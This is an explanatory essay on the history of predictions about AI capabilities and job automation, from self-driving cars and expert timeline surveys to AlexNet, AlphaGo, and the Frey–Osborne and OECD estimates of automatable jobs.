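The other way around the problem was to let the machine learn the rules from examples, as neural networks do. Autor and colleagues wrote in a footnote that neural networks were under development but had so far played little part in the computer revolution. That was fair for the economy as a whole. But one of their examples of a non-routine task was reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque, and by 1998 a neural network from AT&T's laboratories was helping banks to read several million cheques a day.

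### The left turn

In *The new division of labor*, Levy and Murnane (2004) used driving as an example of what computers could not do. A lorry driver has to process a constant stream of sights, sounds and sensations, and they thought a left turn across oncoming traffic involved so many factors that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows. The turn is also one of the hardest manoeuvres for people, because a driver with an ordinary green light has to find a gap in oncoming traffic that no signal is stopping (Popular Science, *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*).

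The evidence at the time supported them. In March 2004 DARPA held its first desert race for driverless vehicles, over 142 miles, and none of the fifteen starters finished. The best covered a little over seven miles. Nineteen months later, Stanley and four other vehicles completed the second race. Neither race involved oncoming traffic. A third, in 2007, took place among moving cars on a disused air base, and six of the eleven finalists completed it. In October 2010 Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles, much of it on public roads in California, with a person at the wheel ready to take over. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, later cited the 2004 prediction alongside this announcement, made only six years after the prediction.

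Stanley shows how engineers got past Polanyi's paradox. Its software had to identify safe ground from laser measurements of the terrain ahead. To train it, a person drove the car through the desert. The software treated the ground the car had driven over as safe and the strips on either side as probably unsafe, then adjusted its settings to tell the two apart. The software learned from the driving itself, so the Stanford team didn't have to write a full description of safe ground and the driver never had to put that knowledge into words.

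A program can learn part of the left turn in the same way. Suppose recordings of thousands of turns show that drivers accept 10% of three-second gaps, half of five-second gaps and 95% of eight-second gaps. From these, a program can estimate how often drivers would accept a six-second gap, and can take account of rain, speed and the size of the oncoming vehicle if the recordings include them. Levy and Murnane were right that a complete set of rules would be hard to discover, but programmers no longer had to discover one. Google's engineers also simplified the task by first sending people to drive the roads and record detailed maps.

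Daniel Susskind argued in 2018 that economists who used the task approach had often underestimated machines in this way. Besides driving, he pointed to legal writing and medical diagnosis, which Autor and colleagues had considered safe from automation. By then, law firms were using software to draft documents, and several systems could diagnose illnesses. His criticism means that "routine" was a poor guide to the future, because the word described how people programmed computers at the time. It does not undo the findings for 1970 to 1998, when programmers did write most rules by hand.

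Drivers' jobs changed much more slowly than the technology. Long Finance's *Future of Employment Presentation Slides* record that Nevada licensed a driverless Google car in 2012, but the license was for testing. Part of the difficulty was proving that the cars were safe. In 2010, Americans drove about 90 million miles for every road death, more than 600 times the total distance Google's cars had driven. A car could drive well for years and still fail in a rare situation that its makers had not seen.

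Driving is also only part of a lorry driver's job, which includes inspecting the vehicle, securing the load and dealing with customers. The sociologist Karen Levy, whose book on the trade was reviewed in Phenomenal World (2022), therefore expected companies to combine drivers with automation and electronic surveillance for some time, and thought a "jobs apocalypse" less likely. By 2026 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. A few companies had begun to run lorries without drivers, but people still drove nearly all lorries. In the mid-2020s, two decades after the first desert race, about two million people in the United States drove heavy lorries for a living.

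## 2006 to 2016: surveys of experts resume as deep learning begins to work

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, to mark fifty years since the workshop that gave AI research its name. The organisers polled the attendees, who included the surviving members of that workshop, other prominent researchers and graduate students. They asked when, at the earliest, machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose more than fifty years and another 41% chose never. The organisers did not publish these results, which appear in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

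In this poll, 19% of the voters expected such a machine within fifty years, compared with 59% in Michie's 1972 poll. Part of the difference comes from the wording, because "every other aspect of human intelligence" is a harder test than Michie's. The drop also fits Moravec's 1998 account of how pessimistic his colleagues had become. *A summary of AI surveys* (Grace, 2015) lists only one poll between the two, a 2005 survey of 26 technology specialists with a median of 2085.

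### The polls of 2009 to 2013

The next polls asked for the years by which people saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, so that respondents could show how uncertain they were. *How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). A small group of researchers had adopted this name for human-level AI because they wanted to work on it directly instead of on separate problems such as vision. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) describes an informal poll at a conference in Oxford in January 2011.

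In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent one questionnaire to four groups, whose answers are in the last five rows of the table. The years are each group's median answers. The AI@50 question was multiple-choice and did not include probabilities, so its row gives only the middle answer.

| Year | People asked | Answers | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
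| 2006 | AI@50 conference | 123 | Unknown | – | After 2056 | – |
| 2009 | AGI-09 conference | 21 | Unknown | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2011 | Oxford conference on machine intelligence | 35 | 41% | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| 2012 | Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| 2012 | Two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| 2013 | Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
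| 2013 | The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2012–2013 | The last four groups together | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that the 21 respondents of 2009, most of them active AI researchers, were probably more optimistic than their field, because people who attend a conference on AGI are likely to think that AGI is worth working on now. Müller and Bostrom's survey shows the effect more clearly because it asked four groups the same question. The AGI group gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and the other three groups put that date between 2048 and 2050.

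The combined date of 2040 depends heavily on people at the AGI conferences, who made up 20% of those invited but supplied 42% of the answers.

Some sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a main lecture at the philosophy conference, wrote back: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check whether the survey had missed others like him, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the matter. Müller and Bostrom also excluded "never" answers from their averages, which 4% of respondents gave for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date.

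Apart from AI@50, the polls agree fairly well, with the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI falling between 2040 and 2050. Grace suspects that this is mostly because the respondents talk to each other and have heard the same famous predictions. The definition also helped to keep the dates early. Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The 2016 survey used the same term with a stricter definition.

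### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which Nilsson had led in the 1980s, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to AAAI, the panel included Margaret Boden, who had warned in 1983 that AI would cut factory and clerical jobs. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombining DNA in 1975.

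The panel discussed the intelligence explosion that Good had described half a century earlier, in which computers design more intelligent computers, which design still better ones. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report overall scepticism about such an explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Some members wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and estimate its likelihood. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the panel, also remarked that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress "somewhat disappointing".

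Their interim report gives neither probabilities nor a date for human-level AI, and someone can doubt an intelligence explosion without expecting human-level AI to arrive late. The most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, for example, gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050. They saw only a 5% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of reaching human level, and a 50% chance within thirty.

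### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Müller and Bostrom warned that forecasts tend to place AI about 25 years away, no matter when they are made. Armstrong and Sotala had already tested this idea on 257 predictions made since 1950 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

Armstrong and Sotala had a reason to expect poor forecasts. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Unlike weather forecasters, who find out the next day, researchers who predict human-level AI may never find out. Armstrong and Sotala added that people can estimate how long familiar kinds of hard work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. As an example, they said that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

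Only 95 of the predictions gave a usable date. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, so that a forecast of "2020 to 2040" would count as 2030. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 forecasts by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

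The resemblance to failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems. Only forecasts whose dates had passed by 2012 could count as failed, so the failed group excludes nearly all long-range forecasts from recent decades. And with only 33 non-experts, a modest difference between them and the experts would be hard to detect.

Muehlhauser objected that the sample was narrow. In the version of the collection he examined, 46 of the 65 individual forecasts came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from the futurists of the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who gathered the forecasts worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit with close ties to the futurists. The institute had also created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Muehlhauser thought people with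 contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

A reanalysis of the data, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, supports him. People who publish forecasts expect human-level AI sooner than similar people who answer surveys. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the 50% dates were 28 to 37 years ahead, outside the supposed cluster. Armstrong and Sotala were right that anyone using such forecasts should allow for much more uncertainty, but their data do not show that AI researchers in general always predict human-level AI in twenty years. The forecasts in the cluster that were made in 2012 give dates between 2028 and 2037, so nobody can yet say whether they were wrong.

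### AlexNet

Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research might contribute most to human-level AI. Respondents chose cognitive science most often, at 48%, while 40% chose neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large data sets. Weeks before the first questionnaires went out, a program that combined neural networks, faster hardware and a large data set had won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin.

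The program was AlexNet, written by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. In the ImageNet competition, programs had to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories such as breeds of dog. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and an error was counted only if all five were wrong. The best error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet cut it to about 15%, while the runner-up had an error rate of 26%.

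The other leading programs relied on descriptions of edges and textures that people had designed. AlexNet learned its own, in these steps:

1. The network takes in the colours of the pixels as numbers.
2. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers from a small patch of the picture by adjustable settings, called weights, and adds up the results.
3. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it. The eighth and last layer produces a score for every category.
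4. The training software compares the scores with the correct label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
5. It repeats this about ninety times over for 1.2 million labelled photographs.

A single unit can illustrate the fourth step. It receives the numbers 2 and 1, has weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and should produce 1. It produces 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5, which is too low. Raising the weights to 0.2 and 0.35 brings the result to 0.75. The first weight rises more because it multiplies the larger number and so affects the result more. AlexNet had 60 million weights, and training them took about a week on two graphics cards made for computer games.

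Researchers call this approach deep learning because the network has many layers. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, dated its main ideas to the mid-1980s in a later set of slides. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he says that these ideas needed far more computing power and data than anyone then had, that many researchers had given up on neural networks, and that the field did not foresee their success. He saw this as support for Moravec's view that weak hardware had held AI back.

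AlexNet supports Moravec's 1998 claim to Hanson that faster computers leave less for programmers to do. But the network also needed more than a million photographs that people had labelled, and Moravec had considered only computing power in his forecasts.

Selman also reported in his slides that, five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers thought progress was accelerating dramatically, and more of them saw human-level AI as approaching. He attributed this mainly to machines having begun to see and hear. Many older planning and reasoning methods had assumed that the machine would be given a description of its surroundings.

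### AlphaGo

In 1998 Duch had described Go as much harder for computers than chess. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Deep Blue also relied on a formula for scoring positions, but nobody had written a good one for Go, because strong players recognise a good position without being able to say exactly how.

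DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built a Go program called AlphaGo that used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. DeepMind trained one network to predict likely moves from 30 million positions in games between strong players, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. Another network learned from these self-played games to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo still looked ahead, but it concentrated on the moves that the first network suggested and judged the resulting positions partly with the second. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

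Many people had expected computers to take longer to beat the best human Go players. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest earlier Go programs, guessed in 2014 that it would take about ten years. A reader commenting on Armstrong's 2012 blog post *AI timeline predictions* expected it to happen "by 2030 or so". Simon had made the opposite error about chess, predicting that computers would win within ten years when it took them forty.

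AlphaGo could only play Go, and it needed far more practice than a person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) estimates that it trained on about a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played about 50,000 games in his lifetime.

### The 2016 survey

Grace and colleagues began their survey less than two months after the match. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Choosing people this way avoided the main weakness of the earlier polls, which was surveying people who had gone to conferences about human-level AI. The invitation did not reveal the subject, so people with strong views on it had no special reason to accept. Respondents had fewer citations and fewer years in the field than a sample of those who did not reply, but neither measure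 was related to the dates people gave.

Most respondents forecast the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which now meant machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The rest forecast the full automation of labor. In each group, half gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this happening, and the other half gave the chance of it happening within certain numbers of years.

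Each person thus supplied three points, each a year paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth rising curve, called a gamma distribution, as closely as they could to each person's points. For every future year, they then averaged the probabilities on all the curves. An invented example with three researchers shows how this works:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
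| Researcher A | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| Researcher B | 10% | 45% | 70% |
| Researcher C | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 23% | 50% | 70% |

The group's 50% date is 2050, although none of the three gave a 50% chance for that year and A and C disagree almost completely.

The fitted curve can also differ from a person's answers, because a gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers and cannot always match three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent to a later round who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The group's result hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that pass through every point.

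On average, the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. Those who took their first degrees in Asia gave it a 50% chance within 30 years, while those who took them in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. Grace and colleagues did not explain this gap.

The survey also asked when AI could first do 32 narrower things, and respondents expected 20 of them within ten years. These are some of the 50% dates:

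| Milestone | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.6 |
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 8 |
| Write simple sorting programs from a description and examples | 8.2 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 9.6 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice than they have had | 17.6 |
| Write a best-selling novel or story | 33 |
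| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest for students | 33.8 |
| Regularly produce theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 43.4 |

Moravec's paradox suggests that AI should learn to do laundry after it learns to write essays, but the respondents expected it to learn laundry four years earlier. They also expected automating mathematical research to take almost as long as automating human work in general.

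AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) found later dates for human-level AI than earlier polls had, despite the advances in deep learning. The half of respondents who answered questions in the same form as Müller and Bostrom's gave a median of 2057, compared with 2040 to 2050 in the earlier polls. The organisers called this surprising after so much progress, though less so because they had used a stricter definition and surveyed a less selected group. Two-thirds of respondents thought that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, but the median career was only six years long.

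### Two questions, 77 years apart

On average, respondents gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor within 122 years, by 2138, which is 77 years later than for HLMI. These two forecasts are inconsistent. Full automation of labor should be possible no later than HLMI, because a job consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job.

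Differences between the people who answered do not explain the gap, since the organisers assigned the questions at random. The averaging did not create it either, because the unprocessed answers show it too. In this table of medians, one half of the respondents answered the first column and the other half the second:

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry driver | 10 | 75% |
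| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Full automation of labor | 90 | 0.01% |
| A job among the last that machines will take over | 100 | 0% |

The most likely explanation is the order of the questions. People who answered about full automation had first considered particular occupations, including AI researcher, and had named one they expected to be among the last automated. They estimated 100 years for that job and 90 for all jobs, so they probably based their answer about all jobs on the hardest case. Those who answered about HLMI were asked directly about "every task", and may have pictured a very capable machine without considering whether it could do any particular difficult job. This would also explain why the HLMI group expected machines to do every task ten years before the other group expected machines to do AI research.

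Respondents may also have taken into account that employers and laws protect jobs, although they were told in both questions to consider only what was feasible. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

A smaller inconsistency appeared within the HLMI question. People who gave a year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put that year 40 years away, but those who gave the probability of it arriving within 40 years answered 30%. Many respondents seem to have had no settled date in mind and to have based their answers on whatever the question brought to mind. A third of those asked said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive.

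This makes any single date from such surveys very weak evidence. Changing the question moved the answer by 77 years, far more than the ten or so years between the AGI researchers and the other groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The answers show that few machine-learning researchers in 2016 thought HLMI likely within twenty years, because even with the wording that produced early dates, they gave it a median chance of 10%. Forecasts for the narrower tasks are more useful, since most had dates close enough to check.

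The gap was still 69 years when the organisers repeated the survey in 2023. Adamczewski proposed pooling the answers to both questions and reporting a range of years, although this averages the contradictory answers without resolving the contradiction. He also checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or full automation, and six of those gave only the earlier date.

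## 2011 to 2019: forecasts of mass job automation reach mainstream economics

The machine-learning researchers who answered the 2016 survey expected the full automation of labor to take more than a century. By then, several prominent economists had begun to worry about machines far less capable than that. In the 1990s, the best-known warning had come from Rifkin, a campaigner, and Krugman had treated it as an elementary mistake. After the 2008 financial crisis, researchers at MIT and Harvard gave similar warnings.

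### *Race Against the Machine*

In the autumn of 2011, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT published a short e-book, *Race Against the Machine*. The American recession had ended two years earlier, but employers were hiring slowly. According to a review of the book in Stanford Social Innovation Review, the country had just had its first decade without net job growth since the Great Depression. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had planned to write about the benefits of innovation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How the Digital Revolution is Affecting Employment*. They instead argued that a "Great Restructuring" had begun, in which computers destroyed jobs faster than the economy created new ones.

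They began with the technology. In an extract printed in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012), they compared Levy and Murnane's 2004 passage about the left turn with Google's driverless cars. Levy and Murnane had also considered complex conversation too hard for computers. In January 2011 the translation company Lionbridge announced the first trial customers for a program that translated companies' online chats with their customers. In one company's test, about 90% of the people chatting found the translations useful.

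A month later IBM's Watson beat the two most successful champions of *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz full of wordplay. For each clue, Watson searched a large library of documents and collected perhaps 300 to 500 possible answers. It then looked for evidence for each one and ranked them by score. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that computers' abilities now passed "from the realm of science fiction into the everyday world" within a few years.

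To explain the sudden progress, they borrowed a story from Kurzweil about an inventor who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first 32 squares hold about one large field's worth of rice, and the rest hold a pile bigger than Mount Everest. If computers doubled in power every 18 months from 1958, when American statisticians began counting information technology as a separate kind of investment, they reached the second half of the board in 2006. The story illustrates doubling well but is a poor way to date anything. Doubling every two years instead moves the halfway point to 2022, and that point isn't special anyway, because each square holds twice as much as the one before.

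Brynjolfsson and McAfee's economic evidence was a chart of American productivity and employment. The two had risen together for decades after the Second World War, but from about 2000 productivity kept rising while employment stalled, which they called the "great decoupling". Labour economists interviewed for MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013) agreed that something had changed, but not that computers were responsible. Richard Freeman of Harvard thought nobody could separate the effects of technology from those of trade and financial crises. David Autor, who had helped to develop the theory of routine tasks, doubted both that technology could cause such an abrupt change and that productivity had grown as strongly as the chart showed.

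A reviewer for Econlib, an economics website, mostly agreed with the book but found it "a bit short on empirical evidence". He quoted its statistic that the United States employed 2.08 people in sales for every million dollars of inflation-adjusted output in 1995, and only 1.79 in 2002. But total output grew by about a quarter in those years, so these figures imply that the number of people in sales went up.

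The book's main achievement was to make the question respectable. Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist who had studied two centuries of technological change, told MIT Technology Review that people had never run out of jobs and that he expected this to continue. Yet when he described a "science-fiction scenario", in which machines take over a broad range of human tasks, he called it "genuinely a question". Brynjolfsson and McAfee later returned to Leontief's comparison in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*

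### Summers and Nilsson

In July 2013 Lawrence Summers, a Harvard economist and former Treasury secretary, spoke to the National Bureau of Economic Research about long-term trends in work. In the printed lecture, *Economic Possibilities for Our Children* (Summers, 2014), he recalled that when he was a student at MIT in the early 1970s, economists presented the automation debate as one between "the stupid Luddite people" and "the smart progressive people". The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The progressives understood that higher output meant higher incomes and more demand. Summers had believed the progressives until a few years before the lecture, but he told the audience, "I'm not so completely certain now."

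One reason was the rising share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were not working. It had been about one in twenty in the 1950s and 1960s. Summers extended the trend, leaving out the ups and downs of the economy, and expected the share to reach between one in six and one in seven by about 2023. The actual share that year was slightly under one in seven, lower than when he spoke. The long rise does not show that machines caused it, and Summers accepted that disability insurance had probably discouraged some men from working.

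He also offered a simple model. Economists usually assume that capital, such as machinery, makes workers more productive, so that more capital means higher wages. Summers supposed that owners could also use some of it to do exactly what workers do:

output = F(βK, L + λ(1 − β)K)

K is the amount of capital and L the number of workers. Owners use a share β of the capital in the ordinary way and the rest to replace labour. Each unit that replaces labour does the work of λ workers. F gives the output that capital and labour produce.

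For an invented example, let there be 100 workers, let λ be 1, and let output be the square root of capital times labour. The wage is what one more worker would add to output:

| | Capital used with labour | Capital replacing labour | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cannot replace workers | 400 | 0 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Capital can replace workers | 250 | 150 | 250 | 0.50 | 20% |
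| The same, with more capital | 500 | 400 | 500 | 0.50 | 10% |

In the first row, a unit of capital earns 0.25 and a worker earns 1.00. Once capital can do a worker's job, its owners move it into that use until it earns 0.50 in both uses. Output rises by a quarter and the wage halves.

The third row shows that the wage in this model stays at 0.50 however much new capital the owners of machines build, because they use part of it as additional labour. Competition among owners therefore does not bring wages back up, although defenders of Simon's wage equation could count on it to do so. The model depends on machines being perfect substitutes for people, and Summers called it a metaphor. But he thought that some kinds of workers might become unable to earn enough to live on.

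He was puzzled that other economists worried about the opposite problem, slow productivity growth. If machines were about to replace everyone, output per worker should have been soaring. He suggested that the explanation was that industries shrink in importance when they become very productive. Between the early 1980s and 2012, official American price indexes fell by 95% for televisions and rose sevenfold for college tuition. People spend a growing share of their money on services such as education and health care, where productivity grows slowly.

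In The Grumpy Economist's *Larry Summers' Martin Feldstein Speech* (2014), the economist John Cochrane wrote that he might call the talk "neo-Luddite" if the word had no negative connotations. Summers's doubts were about the next generation, however, and he did not think robots explained the weak economy of the time. At a Washington panel in February 2015, he and Autor attacked that idea so thoroughly that the Roosevelt Institute's *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015) compared the attack to a mugging.

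After retiring from Stanford, Nils Nilsson also returned to his 1984 argument about the end of work. In *The Future of Work*, he wrote that "this time really is different", because machines would be able to do many of the new jobs as well. This was the third step of his old argument, but he now thought the process had begun. He pointed to assembly-line workers, postal employees and bank tellers, and expected lawyers, radiologists, stockbrokers and newspaper writers to feel the effects soon. In the 1980s he had told people to welcome the change. He still expected a richer society, but he no longer thought anyone had a good answer to the unemployment, and he worried that the American political system would block the reforms needed to share the wealth.

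### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

None of these people had estimated how many jobs were at risk. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, produced the number that newspapers and governments repeated for the rest of the decade. Carl Frey was an economist and Michael Osborne a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford. They thought the old division between routine and non-routine tasks no longer worked, because machines could now learn some non-routine tasks from data. They proceeded as follows:

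1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read official descriptions of 70 occupations and judged whether current technology could do every task in each one, given enough data. They marked an occupation 1 if it could and 0 if it could not, and chose only occupations they felt sure about.
2. They identified three kinds of work that engineers still found hard, and picked nine measures of them from O\*NET, a Labor Department database of occupations. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and handling. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity. The other four were social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.
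3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort things into groups, on the 70 marked occupations. It learned how the marks varied with the nine measures.
4. The classifier then gave all 702 occupations in their data a probability of being automatable.
5. They called a probability above 70% high risk and one below 30% low risk, and added up the jobs in each group.

The database rates how much of each ability an occupation needs. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level, packing oranges quickly a medium one, and open-heart surgery a high one. The classifier calculates a single score, f, from the nine ratings and converts it into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−f). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Occupations with similar ratings get similar scores. If an occupation resembles none of the 70, its score moves towards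 0, so a probability near 50% may only mean that the 70 included no similar occupation.

Frey and Osborne found 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The high-risk group included most jobs in transport, office support and factory production, and many in sales and services. Managers, teachers, scientists, artists and most health workers were at low risk. Low-paid workers and those without degrees were most at risk, whereas computers had previously replaced mainly middle-wage workers.

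To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations and had it predict the marks of the other half, repeating this with a hundred different splits. The classifier scored an occupation marked 1 higher than an occupation marked 0 about 89% of the time. This shows that the marks followed a consistent pattern, but they could still have been wrong. If the researchers had misjudged what machines could do, the classifier would have learned the same mistake.

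Readers often took the 47% as a forecast that almost half of all jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne had written that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They considered only what was technically possible, leaving out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs. They gave the timescale as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They warned about such forecasts by quoting the disputed 1970 promise attributed to Minsky.

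The 47% figure is the share of people whose occupation scored above Frey and Osborne's 70% threshold for high risk, not the average risk. If three occupations of equal size had automation probabilities of 98%, 72% and 68%, two-thirds of their workers would be at high risk. If the last probability rose to 71%, all of them would be.

### Counting tasks instead of occupations

Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that people with the same job title often do quite different things, and that most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of being automatable, but only 24% of these clerks had jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. They gave shop salespeople a 92% chance, but only 4%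 of them worked without either.

Arntz and colleagues used an international survey in which workers described their own tasks. They matched the American respondents to Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities and estimated how these varied with a person's tasks, education and other characteristics. They used these estimates to give each worker an individual probability. Only 9% of American workers had a probability above 70%. The average share across 21 countries was also 9%, with national shares ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria.

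The two estimates differ less in their assumptions about technology than they seem to. Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, without asking engineers for new judgments, and spread them out among individuals, which moved many people from the extremes towards the middle. Suppose an occupation of 100 people has a probability of 95%. If the new method gives 30 of them 75% and the other 70 60%, the number at high risk falls from 100 to 30, although the average probability is still almost 65%.

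A later study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, shows how much the estimate depends on the cutoff for counting a job as at risk. According to a summary on the website beSpacific, the study also looked at tasks within jobs, and found that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had at least a 70% chance of automation. Another 32% had a chance between 50% and 70%. With a cutoff of 50% instead of 70%, the share at risk would have been 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's number.

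The main disagreement is over whether contact with people protects a job. Shop assistants talk to customers all day, but many customers are happy to use a self-service till. Frey and Osborne had considered this, and argued that cashiers and telemarketers deal with people without needing much social skill. The answer depends on whether customers will pay to talk to a person, so counting how often workers talk to customers cannot settle it.

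Arntz and colleagues warned against reading even the 9% as a forecast of job losses, because firms adopt new machines slowly, workers can change what they do, and cheaper production can increase demand. They expected rising inequality to be a bigger problem than mass unemployment, since workers with little education did the most automatable tasks.

### Autor's case for why so many jobs remain

In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) discussed why so much work remained after two hundred years of labour-saving inventions. He argued that people notice the tasks a machine takes over and overlook the tasks it makes more valuable. He used a model named after the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In this model, a product is worthless if any step in making it goes wrong.

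Suppose a job has ten steps, and each goes right 90% of the time. The whole job then succeeds 35% of the time. If a worker does one step more carefully and gets it right 99% of the time, the job's success rate rises to 38%. If machines do the other nine steps with 99% reliability, the same improvement raises the success rate from 82% to 90%, so the worker's care adds more than twice as many percentage points as before.

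Autor's main example was the bank teller. After cash machines spread, the number of tellers in an average American branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, and the number in cities rose by more than 40%, which made up for most of the loss. Changes in banking law had also encouraged new branches. The example later became less convincing, because the number of tellers fell by more than a quarter between 2010 and the early 2020s as customers began to bank on their phones.

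Autor acknowledged that automation hurts some workers. A builder who is good with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator loses when excavators arrive. Even when machines make workers more productive, their pay may stay low if many other people can do the same job. He was more confident about total demand. An average American in 2015 could have lived at the standard of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but few did, because they wanted more than people had in 1915.

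Autor's argument holds only if people can do at least one step in the job better or more cheaply than machines. He thought that flexibility, judgment and common sense would supply such steps for a long time. He conceded that "no fundamental economic law" guarantees every adult a living. He and Nilsson could agree on the economics and still expect different futures, because they disagreed about what machines would be able to do.

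### Divided experts

For *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), the Pew Research Center asked technology experts whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Of the 1,896 who answered, 48% said yes and 52% said no. Nearly all expected AI and robots to be common in daily life by 2025, so they disagreed mainly about the economic effects. Those who answered no mostly argued that new technology had always created jobs, or that some work needs human empathy and judgment. Others thought ten years was too short. Those who answered yes said that machines were now reaching office work, and many feared mass unemployment and social unrest.

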